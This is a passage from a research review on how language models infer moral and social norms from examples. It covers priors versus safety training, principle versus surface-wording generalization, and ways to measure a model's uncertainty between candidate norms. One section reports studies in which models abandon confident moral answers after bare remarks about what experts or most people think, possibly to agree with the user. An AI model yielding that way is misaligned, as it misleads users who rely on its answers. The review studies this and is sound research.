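Nobody appears to have used iterated in-context learning on moral content, although applying it to the forum example would require only a list of rules and the cases each one covers. The method could show, for instance, whether models share people's expectation that a new rule will cover acts but not omissions.

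Researchers have so far measured models' moral defaults more directly. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 50 times per case whether to approve of a player's action in a three-person cooperation game. *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) counted how often models chose one value over another when a dilemma set the two in conflict. It suggests that care and fairness may be better represented in training data than loyalty and sanctity.

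Such figures show which answer a model favors but not how strongly. A model might approve of an act 50 times out of 50 whether its prior odds were 100 to 1 or a million to 1, a difference equal to six lunches' worth of evidence in the office example. The cooperation study also set the models to give their most probable answer each time, so 50 identical answers there would provide little more evidence than one.

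### What training makes improbable and what it makes a model reject

A model may resist the lunch norm because pretraining made such a norm seem unlikely in any office, or because safety training taught it not to endorse theft. More examples should eventually overcome the first kind of resistance, but they may not affect the second, since a model can be certain that a group allows something and still call it wrong.

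The simplest way to separate a group's norm from the model's own moral judgment is to ask both "What does this office forbid?" and "What is wrong?" The labeled cases are direct evidence of what the office forbids, but a few people's tolerance of theft hardly bears on whether theft is wrong. Researchers often blur this distinction by asking only whether an act is "acceptable".

Comparing versions of the same model helps too. The table shows what to expect after enough cases to persuade an unbiased learner.

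| Reason for resisting | Base model, asked about the group | Finished model, asked about the group | Finished model, asked what is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining makes the norm improbable | Learns slowly | Learns slowly | Depends on its values |
| Safety training affects only its own verdicts | Learns | Learns | Doesn't change |
| Safety training also affects its descriptions of others | Learns | Resists | Doesn't change |

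Post-training changes more than values, which complicates this comparison. Wei and colleagues found that PaLM, a Google model, fell to 31 percent accuracy with all labels reversed, while versions that Google had trained to follow instructions stayed at about chance. Yet the instruction-trained versions were better than the originals at learning meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar". Instruction training had improved their ability to learn from examples but also made them rely even more on what words normally mean.

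*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further training on tasks with arbitrary labels restored the ability to follow reversed ones, even though it included no reversed labels. None of this involved safety, so a researcher who compared only a base model with a finished one could mistake an effect of instruction training for one of safety training. They could separate the two effects by also testing a helpful-only version, like the ones Anthropic keeps, but outside researchers usually can't study one.

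Outsiders could instead compare two odd norms that a model finds equally improbable, one harmful and one harmless. One office might let people take each other's lunches, while another requires everyone to knock twice on the fridge. If the model accepts the knocking norm after four cases but still denies after forty that the first office has its lunch norm, improbability can't explain the difference. This design requires measuring both priors first, so the lack of measured moral priors is a practical obstacle.

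### Moral answers that change too easily

Models may resist eight reversed labels and then give up a moral judgment because somebody disagrees. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, asked nine models two-option questions about facts and morals, then repeated them with a remark that experts or most people favored one answer. The remarks gave no reasons. The researchers calculated

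A = share of wrong answers corrected after a helpful remark / share of right answers abandoned after a misleading one

A model that ignores the direction of the pressure has an A of about 1. On factual questions, the models corrected 40.2 percent of their wrong answers and abandoned 31.8 percent of their right ones, and A averaged 1.58 across models. On moral questions, they corrected 36.8 percent and abandoned 37.1 percent, and A averaged 1.04. Kim and Flanigan call the result on moral questions directional blindness.

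The moral result has a serious weakness. Before any pressure, the models agreed with the benchmark's moral answers only 50.3 percent of the time, about what guessing would achieve. If a model's answers are unrelated to the benchmark's, they are marked right or wrong effectively at random. "Helpful" and "misleading" remarks then both just contradict the model, so it should yield to them equally often, and A will be about 1 whatever the model is like. Even GPT-4o scored 48.6 percent on these questions, so something may have gone wrong when the researchers converted them to a two-option format.

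The factual result is not uniform either, since three of the nine models had an A below 1. But the models did often change their moral answers, even when they were confident. Misleading remarks overturned 41.2 percent of the moral answers and 19.3 percent of the factual answers to which a model had given a probability above 0.9. The models differed widely: overall, Llama-3.1-70B abandoned 10.4 percent of its moral answers and GPT-4o-mini abandoned 68.2 percent. Most of the models were already old when the study appeared.

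Asking models to reason before answering raised the moral figures to about 51 percent in both directions. Telling them to judge independently of what others thought lowered both figures to about 17 percent. Neither instruction made the changes more selective.

It makes sense for a learner with no idea of the answer to defer to experts. If an expert's endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 4, it should raise an undecided learner's probability for the endorsed answer from 0.5 to 0.8. But it should only move a learner who starts at 100 to 1 against to 25 to 1 against. A confident model that gives way to one remark is either treating it as far stronger evidence than that or trying to agree with the user instead of answering the question. Social pressure is different from labeled cases, so this doesn't show that models would adopt a taught norm just as readily, but it suggests that their resistance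 depends heavily on how they are challenged.

### Rules that cost lives

People have strong moral priors too. In *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* (2025), participants chose which of two groups of hostages to save. Each group appeared as figures inside the spots of a die. During 30 training choices, the groups were the same size, and feedback taught some participants to save the group on the die with fewer spots and others to save the group on the die with more. Participants learned these unusual rules well and kept using them for 20 more choices without feedback.

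In a second experiment with 240 people, the groups differed in size during those last 20 choices. People saved the larger group 96 or 97 percent of the time when the learned rule favored it, and 66 or 67 percent of the time when the rule favored the smaller group. People who had received no feedback saved the larger group 85 to 89 percent of the time.

When an arbitrary rule about dots conflicted with saving more people, most choices saved the larger group, but about a third still followed the rule. The paper's conclusion that people maximize utility in such conflicts is therefore true only of the majority of choices. People who had followed the rule more consistently in training later saved the larger group less often. The paper treats this negative correlation as evidence that people switched from the rule to maximizing utility, but it is evidence against a switch.

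The people who saved the larger group may not have been resisting the rule. Every training choice had equal numbers, so "fewer spots" and "fewer spots, if the numbers are equal" both fitted the feedback perfectly. The likelihood ratio between the two rules was 1 for each choice, and it was still 1 after all 30. When the numbers differed, people had only their priors to go on. To find out how much evidence it takes to overcome the prior, the experimenters would have to mark people wrong for saving more lives, which they deliberately avoided.

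Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) found in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* that people's general approach to dilemmas can shift quickly. Across four experiments with 2,328 participants, people made 13 choices between following a moral rule and following a cost–benefit calculation, and saw the consequences each time. They moved toward whichever approach had turned out better. But they learned from the consequences of their choices, while a model with labeled cases in its prompt usually sees only verdicts.

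### When a model should resist

A model's resistance to a taught norm can be a fault in one job and intended in another. If a forum's moderators allow shoe advertisements and their model keeps removing the ads, its prior about spam is interfering with its work. An anthropologist's assistant also fails at its task if its own norms keep it from reporting what a community permits. In both cases the model has to learn what the group allows, and it is learning badly if it needs many more examples than its prior justifies.

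An assistant that will delete posts or spend money based on an inferred norm has reason to ask for more evidence than one that only describes the norm. The same reasoning applies to the employee in the office. Suppose that taking a lunch when the office forbids it is 19 times as bad as going hungry when the office allows it. She should then wait until the odds that lunch is allowed are more than 19 to 1, which takes six unchallenged lunches instead of four.

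Some norms should not become acceptable to a model however many examples it sees. A group may sincerely permit its members to humiliate newcomers, and a hundred examples would only make the model more certain of this. A developer who wants the model to refuse to join in needs to give it a commitment that doesn't depend on how likely the group is to permit the behavior. A stronger prior against the norm would be a poor substitute because it would make the model wrong about what the group permits, and ten clear cases would overturn even a prior of a million to one, by the same arithmetic as in the fridge example.

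## Whether models generalize by principle or by surface similarity

A model that has read six stories in which someone takes a lunch from the office fridge and nobody objects may have learned that the office shares its food, or only that stories about this fridge end in "allowed". Asking it about a seventh such lunch wouldn't show which it learned, because both lead to the same answer.

A learner generalizes by principle if it judges a new case by the feature that made the examples acceptable or unacceptable. It generalizes by surface similarity if it judges the case by how closely the wording, characters or setting resemble those in the examples. Researchers can tell the two apart by testing the learner on cases that share only the principle or only the wording with the examples.

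### One norm, four kinds of case

Suppose a prompt describes three cases, all marked "not allowed". In the first, a client tells a lawyer in confidence that the client's company is about to merge, and the lawyer buys shares in it. In the other two, an accountant and a banker do the same. The norm behind all three is that nobody may profit from information given in confidence. The table shows how each kind of learner would judge four new cases.

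| New case | Similar wording? | Breaks the norm? | Verdict by principle | Verdict by similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A broker learns from a client in confidence that his company is about to merge, and buys shares in it | Yes | Yes | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| A lawyer learns from a client's press release that her company is about to merge, and buys shares in it | Yes | No | Allowed | Not allowed |
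| A girl promises not to tell anyone which part her friend wants in the school play, then gets in first and takes it | No | Yes | Not allowed | Allowed |
| A boy waters his grandmother's tomatoes | No | No | Allowed | Allowed |

Only the press release and school play cases provide evidence of how the learner generalizes. Most existing tests weren't designed to include such cases. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that they mainly test whether models match human judgments on curated scenarios.

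Models already know about insider trading, so an experimenter should again measure how much the examples change their answers, or use a more unusual norm, such as a club rule that forbids members to profit from anything they learned on a Tuesday.

The experimenter can use a program to compare the wording of scenarios. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares versions of a scenario by counting the words they share and, separately, by using a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. On the second measure, rewritten scenarios had an average similarity of 0.90 to their originals, compared with 0.27 for random pairs. But Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, caution that these measures are not sensitive to normative content, so people have to judge whether two cases fall under the same norm.

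### Small changes in wording

The best-known evidence that models follow wording comes from *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025). Earlier researchers had found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's moral ratings and people's. Schröder and colleagues took 30 of the same scenarios and changed a few words in each, sometimes only one letter, so that the wording stayed similar but the meaning changed. They asked 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). They gave the models the same instructions, plus some example scenarios with ratings.

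| Change in the scenario | People's average rating | GPT-4o-mini's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Taking a shortcut on → running on a marathon course in order to win | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
| Trying to find the owner of → the key to a briefcase | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
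| Rescuing an injured kitten from a tree → a tree from an injured kitten | 3.05 → 0.80 | 3.78 → 3.61 |

People's average rating changed sign in 8 of the 30 scenarios, but GPT-4o-mini's never did. The two kitten sentences contain exactly the same words, so a program that only counted words couldn't tell them apart.

Schröder and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama-3.1 70b and CENTAUR, a version of that Llama model trained further on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments.

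| Rater | Average change in rating | Correlation of original with reworded ratings | Correlation with people on reworded scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | 0.54 | |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1 70b | 1.18 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| CENTAUR | 1.25 | 0.83 | 0.61 |

On the original scenarios, every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or more. A high correlation was easy to reach because these scenarios were all clearly good or clearly bad. A program that gave every good deed +4 and every bad deed −4 would have correlated with people's ratings at 0.99.

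The human ratings also need careful interpretation, because many of the changes made a scenario bizarre instead of reversing its moral meaning, and people often responded with ratings near the middle of the scale. Someone who gives 0.80 to rescuing a tree from a kitten may just be baffled. A model might read the same sentence as a mistaken version of the original, although the instructions said that strange wording was not an error. GPT-4o-mini's response to the marathon scenario is harder to excuse, because it rated running on the course in order to win, as every serious competitor does, slightly worse than cheating.

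The study therefore provides good evidence that two OpenAI models followed wording far more than people did. The evidence for the other two is weaker. Their ratings moved a little over half as far as people's. After correction for multiple tests, their correlations between original and reworded ratings did not differ reliably from the human one, though a separate analysis found that rewording affected them differently from people. All four models are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated the study with the leading models of 2026. The study also covers only cases like the press release, where the wording stays the same and the meaning changes, so a model that failed it might still recognize a broken confidence in a school play.

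Later work gives another reason not to infer much from matching ratings. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) compared how people and five models judge whistleblowers. The models broadly reproduced some patterns in people's judgments, but they judged the whistleblowers to be more prosocial and less hostile than people did. A model can therefore give a human-like verdict while interpreting the actor's motives differently, and moral principles often concern motives.

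### Details that shouldn't matter

Researchers can also leave the moral content alone and change something irrelevant. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, collected 60 short stories and pictures with no bearing on the dilemmas that followed. A pleasant story might describe a picnic, a neutral one getting ready for work and an unpleasant one a bad smell. The prompt gave one of the stories and then, "later", a choice such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. The researchers measured

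probability of following the moral rule = p(follows) / (p(follows) + p(violates))

In cases with an obvious right answer, unpleasant stories lowered this probability by more than 30 percent on average for Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. But compared with a neutral story, the largest drop for any model was only a little over 10 percent. Most of Llama's drop therefore came from having an irrelevant story in the prompt at all, and even pleasant stories made Llama less likely to follow the rule.

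Shaw and colleagues also had the models judge other people's conduct. Unpleasant stories made Qwen3-4B over 20 percent more likely to call an everyday act wrong, while GPT-4.1, the largest of the four models they tested, was mostly unaffected. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant details didn't reliably reduce the effect, and increased it in two of them.

Letting a model reason first reduced the effect but didn't remove it. In one case, after reading about an untidy roommate, Qwen3-4B reasoned that the user might be in a bad mood and choose accordingly, whereas a learner applying a principle would have ignored the roommate. The model was working out what someone in that position would probably do, which is how Leibo and colleagues think people decide.

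Rewording alone can have similar effects. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) retold a published story about insider trading in many morally equivalent ways. Four models' decisions varied a great deal with the wording. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never broke the rule in 27,000 reworded trials. They may have a firm objection to insider trading, or training may have taught them to recognize this particular story. The paper notes that its data can't distinguish these explanations. A story with the same principle but a different plot, such as the one about the school play, could distinguish them, because a model that had only learned to recognize the published story would have no reason to object to what the girl did.

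### Stating a rule and applying it

A model can state a rule correctly and then fail to follow it, so being able to say what a norm is doesn't settle whether the model has learned the principle. *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) showed this with GPT-4, using puzzles about lists, colored grids, machines and invented words. GPT-4 proposed rules that might explain a few examples, a separate program checked them, and GPT-4 revised the best one.

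GPT-4 was good at proposing rules but worse at applying them. In a task that involved translating commands in an invented language, a program that applied GPT-4's rules solved more than 80 percent of the problem sets. When GPT-4 applied the same rules itself, it solved almost none. The scoring exaggerates the difference, because a set counted as solved only if every answer was right. A model that applied a rule correctly 80 percent of the time would get all ten answers in a set right only about 11 percent of the time. But the gap appeared consistently across the tasks.

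Two other results bear more directly on surface similarity. GPT-4 did worse when the invented words stood for other invented words instead of English ones, although the grammar was identical. When one of its rules failed, it usually added an exception. For instance, it changed "remove the value 2" to a rule that removed 6 if the list contained it and otherwise removed 2. A learner who treated the forum's norm this way would compile a list of banned products and never consider that the moderators might object to advertising.

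Qiu and colleagues used symbolic puzzles, partly because models were less likely to have seen them in training, so the results provide little evidence about how models learn moral norms. No one appears to have published a repeat of the study with reasoning models, which can write out each step as they apply a rule and may well do much better.

Zhu and Lazar provide the closest recent evidence on morals. They took 100 dilemmas from a set for which philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should cover, and compared how many of those points a model included when asked to write such a list and when asked only to analyze the dilemma.

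| Model | Points covered in its own list | Score for its analysis | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% | 18.1 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% | 19.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% | 11.7 points |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% | 32.7 points |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% | 26.8 points |

They conclude that models know the relevant considerations and that earlier tests underestimated the models. They also attribute some of the low scores to the philosophers' lists, 44 percent of which did not meet the dataset's requirement that points be general. Correcting this raised models' scores by an average of 18.4 points, so the leading models may have little trouble using what they know.

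However, LLaMA 3.1 8B covered more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. If a small model from 2024 can match the best models at listing considerations, listing them is weak evidence of moral ability. The analyses distinguish the models much better. In the two LLaMA models, the gap between knowing a consideration and using it was 27 to 33 points, and the philosophers' lists probably don't account for all of it.

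A model can also state a principle without using it to make its judgments. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) rated models' justifications and choices of action by stage of moral development, and some models gave high-stage justifications for low-stage choices. To test whether a model applies the norm it states, an experimenter could ask it to state the norm behind the three cases and then judge the press release and the school play. A model that names confidentiality but condemns the lawyer who read a press release is judging by the wording despite having stated the principle.

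### Training on ethical frameworks

Training can change how models choose in moral dilemmas they haven't seen. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to follow one of three ethical frameworks. A utilitarian asks which action does the most good, a deontologist asks what duties and prohibitions apply, and a virtue ethicist asks what a good person would do. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, reasoned through 680 dilemmas within each framework to decide which action the framework favored. For example, it decided that a utilitarian would kill a wounded enemy who would soon be able to fight again, and that a deontologist and a virtue ethicist would refuse.

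An and Du kept the 171 dilemmas on which the frameworks disagreed. They used reinforcement learning to train separate versions of the model on 119 of them, then tested each version on 50 others without mentioning any framework. The alignment score rose from 0.207 to 0.964 for the utilitarian version and to 0.657 for the deontological version. Training for virtue ethics brought no improvement.

These scores are not percentages of dilemmas. An and Du measured the share s of a framework's favored actions that the model chose, then converted the shares into scores that add up to one:

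score for framework f = exp(s_f / τ) / Σ exp(s_f′ / τ)

A small τ exaggerates differences. At τ = 0.2, a model that chose the virtuous action 70 percent of the time and each of the other two 50 percent of the time would score 0.58 for virtue and 0.21 for each of the others. The untrained model's scores were almost exactly these. An and Du also reported the best score each version reached during training, measured on the test dilemmas, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new dilemmas.

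Something still transferred, but it is unclear what. The reward included extra points for using words associated with the framework, which encouraged the model to learn the vocabulary as well as the principle. The model could also have relied on the order of the options. In the dataset's evaluation dilemmas, the deontological framework favored the first action 74.7 percent of the time and the utilitarian one 58.5 percent. This difference can only come from dilemmas where the two disagree. If those made up a quarter of the total, as in the whole collection, always choosing the second action would have given the utilitarian answer in at least 64 percent of them. In An and Du's examples, the first action is often to refuse and the second to act, so a model could also do well by choosing whichever option doesn't begin with a refusal.

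The crossed design would help here too. The test could include dilemmas where refusing does the most good, worded like those where acting does.

Even a clear success would not show that models learn principles from examples in a prompt, because the training changed the model's weights over as many as 150 steps, using rewards for its own attempts, and the test prompts contained no examples. The frameworks also surely appeared in the model's pretraining data, so it may have learned which familiar framework to apply, whereas a model given three labeled cases has to infer the norm from them.

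### Evidence from inside the network

Two learners can give the same verdicts for different reasons, so some researchers look at a model's internal activity. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied 14 models using a psychological theory that divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For care, they took a model's average activity over stories about harm and subtracted its average over other stories. The result is a direction, a pattern of activity that should be stronger when a text concerns care.

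Yu and colleagues then tested these directions on Reddit posts that people had labeled. In all seven base models, each of the five directions separated posts about its moral foundation from a baseline of ordinary social norms, though sometimes only slightly. The structure therefore comes from pretraining, and post-training only alters it. When they added a direction to a model's activity, the model's answers to a moral questionnaire shifted as expected in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation.

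This shows that models represent moral subjects in a way that influences their answers, but not that they apply principles, because a direction for care might track words about suffering. When Yu and colleagues broke the directions into smaller components, some of the care components responded to physical suffering and others to emotional distress, which are topics more than principles.

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) tested this possibility with pairs of moral items and closely matched non-moral ones, such as a harm to others and the same harm to oneself. Interfering with components that researchers had labeled "moral" affected both items in a pair about equally, by 5.9 and 5.4 percent in one small Llama model. The effect on the moral item was reliably greater in only 3 of 56 combinations, and then by just one or two points. Yet the models' behavior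 distinguished the moral items from the non-moral ones in 11 of 28 combinations, and never in the wrong direction. The models must therefore tell the two apart mostly through something other than the components labeled "moral."

Crossed cases could make such searches more precise. If researchers subtracted a model's activity on the press release from its activity on the confidential tip, the activity related to the lawyer, the merger and the shares would largely cancel out. They could then add the difference to the model's activity while it judged the school play without the promise of secrecy. If the model began to object, it would probably be using a representation of confidentiality that doesn't depend on finance.

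### How much people rely on similarity

People judge by similarity too. Someone deciding whether to repeat a piece of gossip may think of the last time they got into trouble for it, without formulating any rule. When no simple rule fitted the numbers they saw, Tenenbaum's participants judged new numbers by how close they were to those. Shaw and colleagues also cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less helpful, though critics question whether such experiments are sound. So it would be unfair to require models to ignore surface features completely.

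The contrast between principle and similarity isn't always sharp. Judges who follow precedent compare a new case with earlier ones in the respects that matter legally. If a learner compares cases by whether somebody broke a confidence, there is no difference between judging by similarity and judging by principle. The dispute is about which features a learner uses and how much weight it gives them.

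Crossed cases make it possible to estimate those weights:

log odds of "not allowed" = b + p × (breaks the norm) + s × (similar wording)

Each expression in brackets is 1 if the description applies and 0 if it doesn't. The share of the total that comes from the principle is p / (p + s). The table shows this share for invented answers from a group of people and from a model.

| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
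| Confidential tip | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Press release | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| School play | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Tomatoes | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Weight on principle (p) | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Weight on wording (s) | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Principle's share | 72% | 46% |

Both groups use principle and wording here, but the model relies more on wording. How much each group relies on wording depends on the material, and a more outlandish change of setting would make both rely on it more. People and models therefore have to judge the same cases to be comparable. Schröder and colleagues gave both the same cases but kept the wording almost constant, so their data provide some information about the effect of principle (p) but none about the effect of surface similarity (s). Models also don't always favor surface similarity, since o1-mini relied on mathematical rules even more than people did in the number game.

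## How uncertain models are between candidate norms

A model may give a probability of 0.60 that the girl in the school play broke the norm because it is uncertain whether the norm covers all confidences or only financial ones. Or it may be certain that the norm covers all confidences but uncertain whether a promise about a school play is serious enough to count. More labeled cases can settle which norm a group has, but they can't settle a case on which the norm is vague or the people who share it disagree. Statisticians call uncertainty about which hypothesis is true epistemic, and uncertainty that would remain even if we knew which was true aleatoric.

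A good learner should still have a lot of epistemic uncertainty after two cases. Suppose the forum's newcomer has seen two removed posts, both software advertisements that contain links. Even under strong sampling, two examples raise the odds of a narrow rule over one twice as wide by only a factor of four, so a newcomer who is nearly certain must have got most of that certainty from the prior.

Say the two posts leave the newcomer with probabilities of 0.6 for "no software advertisements", 0.3 for "no advertisements" and 0.1 for "no links". Entropy measures this uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip:

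H = −Σ P(h) × log₂ P(h)

The three norms contribute 0.442, 0.521 and 0.332 bits to the newcomer's uncertainty, which totals about 1.30 bits. Three equally probable norms would give 1.58 bits, and certainty about one norm would give 0.

People can disagree a lot about moral cases even when they have the same information. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people read 100 dilemmas along with the consequences of each action. They agreed almost perfectly about what was best for the person described, but any two of them agreed on which action was preferable only 65 to 69 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent if they had guessed. A model that had learned everything these three people have in common should still be unsure which action one of them would choose.

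### What a question can reveal

The newcomer could reduce the uncertainty by asking the moderators about a hypothetical post. The expected information gain of a question is

gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | norm)

The first term is the uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if the newcomer knew the norm. If the moderators enforce their rule without exceptions, the second term is zero.

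| Hypothetical post | Norms that forbid it | Expected gain (bits) | Uncertainty left on average (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe advertisement with a link | No advertisements, no links | 0.97 | 0.32 |
| Shoe advertisement without a link | No advertisements | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| Gardening question with a link | No links | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| Software advertisement with a link | All three | 0 | 1.30 |

The shoe advertisement with a link is the best choice because it separates the software rule from the other two. There is a 0.6 probability that the moderators will say the post is fine, in which case the newcomer will know the rule. There is a 0.4 probability that they will say it isn't, which leaves the other two norms at 0.75 and 0.25, or 0.81 bits of uncertainty. The expected remaining uncertainty is therefore 0.4 × 0.81, or about 0.32 bits.

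If the moderators overlook a tenth of violations, the gain from this question falls to 0.76 bits, because a post that stays up no longer proves that the rule allows it. Some questions provide no information about the rule. For example, a user might post a story about writing a photo app, with the app's address visible in a screenshot. If the moderators would be evenly split over this post under any of the three rules, the answer is as uncertain as a coin flip but doesn't help identify which rule they have. A newcomer who chose questions only by how uncertain the answer is would ask about this post first.

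### Uncertainty in verdicts

The quickest way to measure a model's uncertainty is to ask whether a post is forbidden and read the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no" as the next word. If a model had the newcomer's beliefs, it would give "yes" a probability of 0.4 for the shoe advertisement with a link. But a model would also give 0.4 if it swapped the probabilities of the last two norms, or if it was certain of a rule that the moderators enforce 40 percent of the time.

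Asking about several posts would distinguish the first two possibilities. To test whether the model expects erratic enforcement, a researcher could tell it that the moderators had removed the shoe advertisement with a link, then ask about one without a link. The model's probability should rise from 0.3 to 0.75 if it was uncertain about the norm, but should hardly change if it only expected the moderators to be erratic.

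Token probabilities are also less useful for models that reason before they answer. After a page of reasoning that concludes the post is allowed, the probability of "no" will be close to 1, even if the reasoning could easily have gone the other way. Researchers can instead run the model many times, reasoning included, and count the verdicts. This captures the variation in the reasoning, unless the model always picks its most probable next word. But it takes a lot of computation, and with 20 runs, an estimated probability of 0.4 has a standard error of 0.11. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* that sampling methods are often computationally demanding or poorly calibrated. They train models to state an uncertainty figure based on how much the models' sampled answers vary.

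Sampling a model's verdicts repeatedly can also show whether it reproduces disagreement among people. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compares the spread of models' verdicts with the spread of human verdicts on 1,618 dilemmas from an online advice forum. The models justified their verdicts with a narrower set of values than people did. The ten most common values made up 81.6 percent of mentions for models and 35.2 percent for people. But a model could match the human spread exactly and still be too certain about which norm a particular group has.

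### Uncertainty in stated rules

Researchers can also ask the model for the rule itself, perhaps 100 times, and count how often each rule appears. They have to count rules that mean the same thing together, since "no ads" and "advertising is banned" are one norm. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) groups sampled answers by meaning and uses the group sizes to measure confidence. But small differences in wording can change what a norm forbids. "No promotion" might forbid a charity appeal that "no advertisements" allows, so it may be safer to group rules by the verdicts they imply on a fixed list of posts.

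This measure comes closest to the probabilities we want because it concerns norms directly. However, how often a model proposes a rule may not match the probability it assigns to that rule. Ellis's number-game program discarded duplicate proposals before weighing the rules, so proposing a rule repeatedly didn't increase its weight.

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) reports more serious problems when models played 20 Questions, in which a player identifies a hidden target by asking yes-or-no questions. The models' guesses were concentrated on a few possibilities. Even GPT-4o often proposed targets that contradicted answers it had already received, and both problems got worse as the game went on. The researchers' program discarded the contradictory guesses and treated the rest as equally probable. GPT-4o then identified 93 percent of hidden animals, compared with 25 percent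 when the program used the raw guesses. However, equal weights can overstate uncertainty, and they would raise the newcomer's from 1.30 bits to 1.58.

The rules a model states may also differ from the ones that determine its verdicts. GPT-4 could state rules for puzzles but then failed to apply them, so a model that states a good range of possible norms may still give overconfident verdicts.

### Stated confidence

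A researcher can ask a model how confident it is, but the confidence it states is a different measure from its token probabilities. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), six summaries of Gemma 3's token probabilities together explained only about 10 percent of the variation in its stated confidence. This result doesn't show which measure is more accurate, and earlier studies disagree. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that which one appears more accurate can depend on how researchers compare them, even when the answers are identical.

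Models also tend to repeat a few numbers when they state their confidence. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) proposes also using the probabilities of the digits the model didn't write. For example, if a model is 60 percent likely to write "90" and 40 percent likely to write "70", its average confidence is 82, whichever number it writes.

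A single number also leaves out what the model is unsure about. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) reports better results from asking the model for a probability for each candidate answer, including "none of the above". The forum version would ask a model to divide 100 points among the three norms and "some other rule". The weakness is that the list supplies hypotheses the model might never have considered.

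### The questions a model asks

A model's questions to the moderators may show what it is uncertain about. If it asks about another software advertisement with a link, it probably hasn't noticed that all three rules forbid one. But a model may also ask a poor question because it is bad at choosing questions. When Choudhury and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the most informative question from the candidates their program used, it found 70 percent of the animals, compared with 93 percent when the program calculated each question's information gain.

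A model's choice of question is also weak evidence of how uncertain it is. The newcomer should ask about the shoe advertisement with a link if the three norms have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and also if they have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, although uncertainty is higher in the second case (1.57 bits rather than 1.30). Models may also differ in the kinds of information they prefer to seek, and *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) simulates how these preferences affect a series of questions. It therefore makes sense to score a model's questions separately from its conclusions, as *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) does.

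In an early study, *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 questioned people about their own moral norms. The researchers recruited 388 people for tasks on three subjects, one of which was when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. Some people answered GPT-4's questions for up to five minutes, while others wrote a paragraph about their views. GPT-4 then predicted their answers to new cases. On the bread task, its predictions were better after it questioned people than with no information about them, but the researchers couldn't show that questioning worked better than the paragraphs.

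GPT-4 tended to give the same answer to every test case when it had to say yes or no, so Li and colleagues asked for probabilities. They scored each prediction by the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. This score rewards overconfidence. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that someone will say yes. A model that reports 0.7 will score 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.58, on average, while a model that reports 1 will score 0.70. The study therefore can't show whether GPT-4 was as unsure as it should have been. With a score based on squared error, reporting 0.7 would have earned the best average score.

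Choudhury and colleagues followed up on this study. They had models play 20 Questions and also learn the film tastes of 200 invented users by asking five multiple-choice questions, with a language model answering for each user. They also tested a version of their method based only on how uncertain each answer was. When GPT-4o played 20 Questions with animals, this version scored 88 percent, nearly as well as the full method. On films, it did no better than just telling the model to ask good questions. Knowing someone's general taste in films isn't enough to predict all their answers, just as knowing their moral norm often isn't enough to predict how they will judge hard cases.

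### Training a model on a Bayesian learner's guesses

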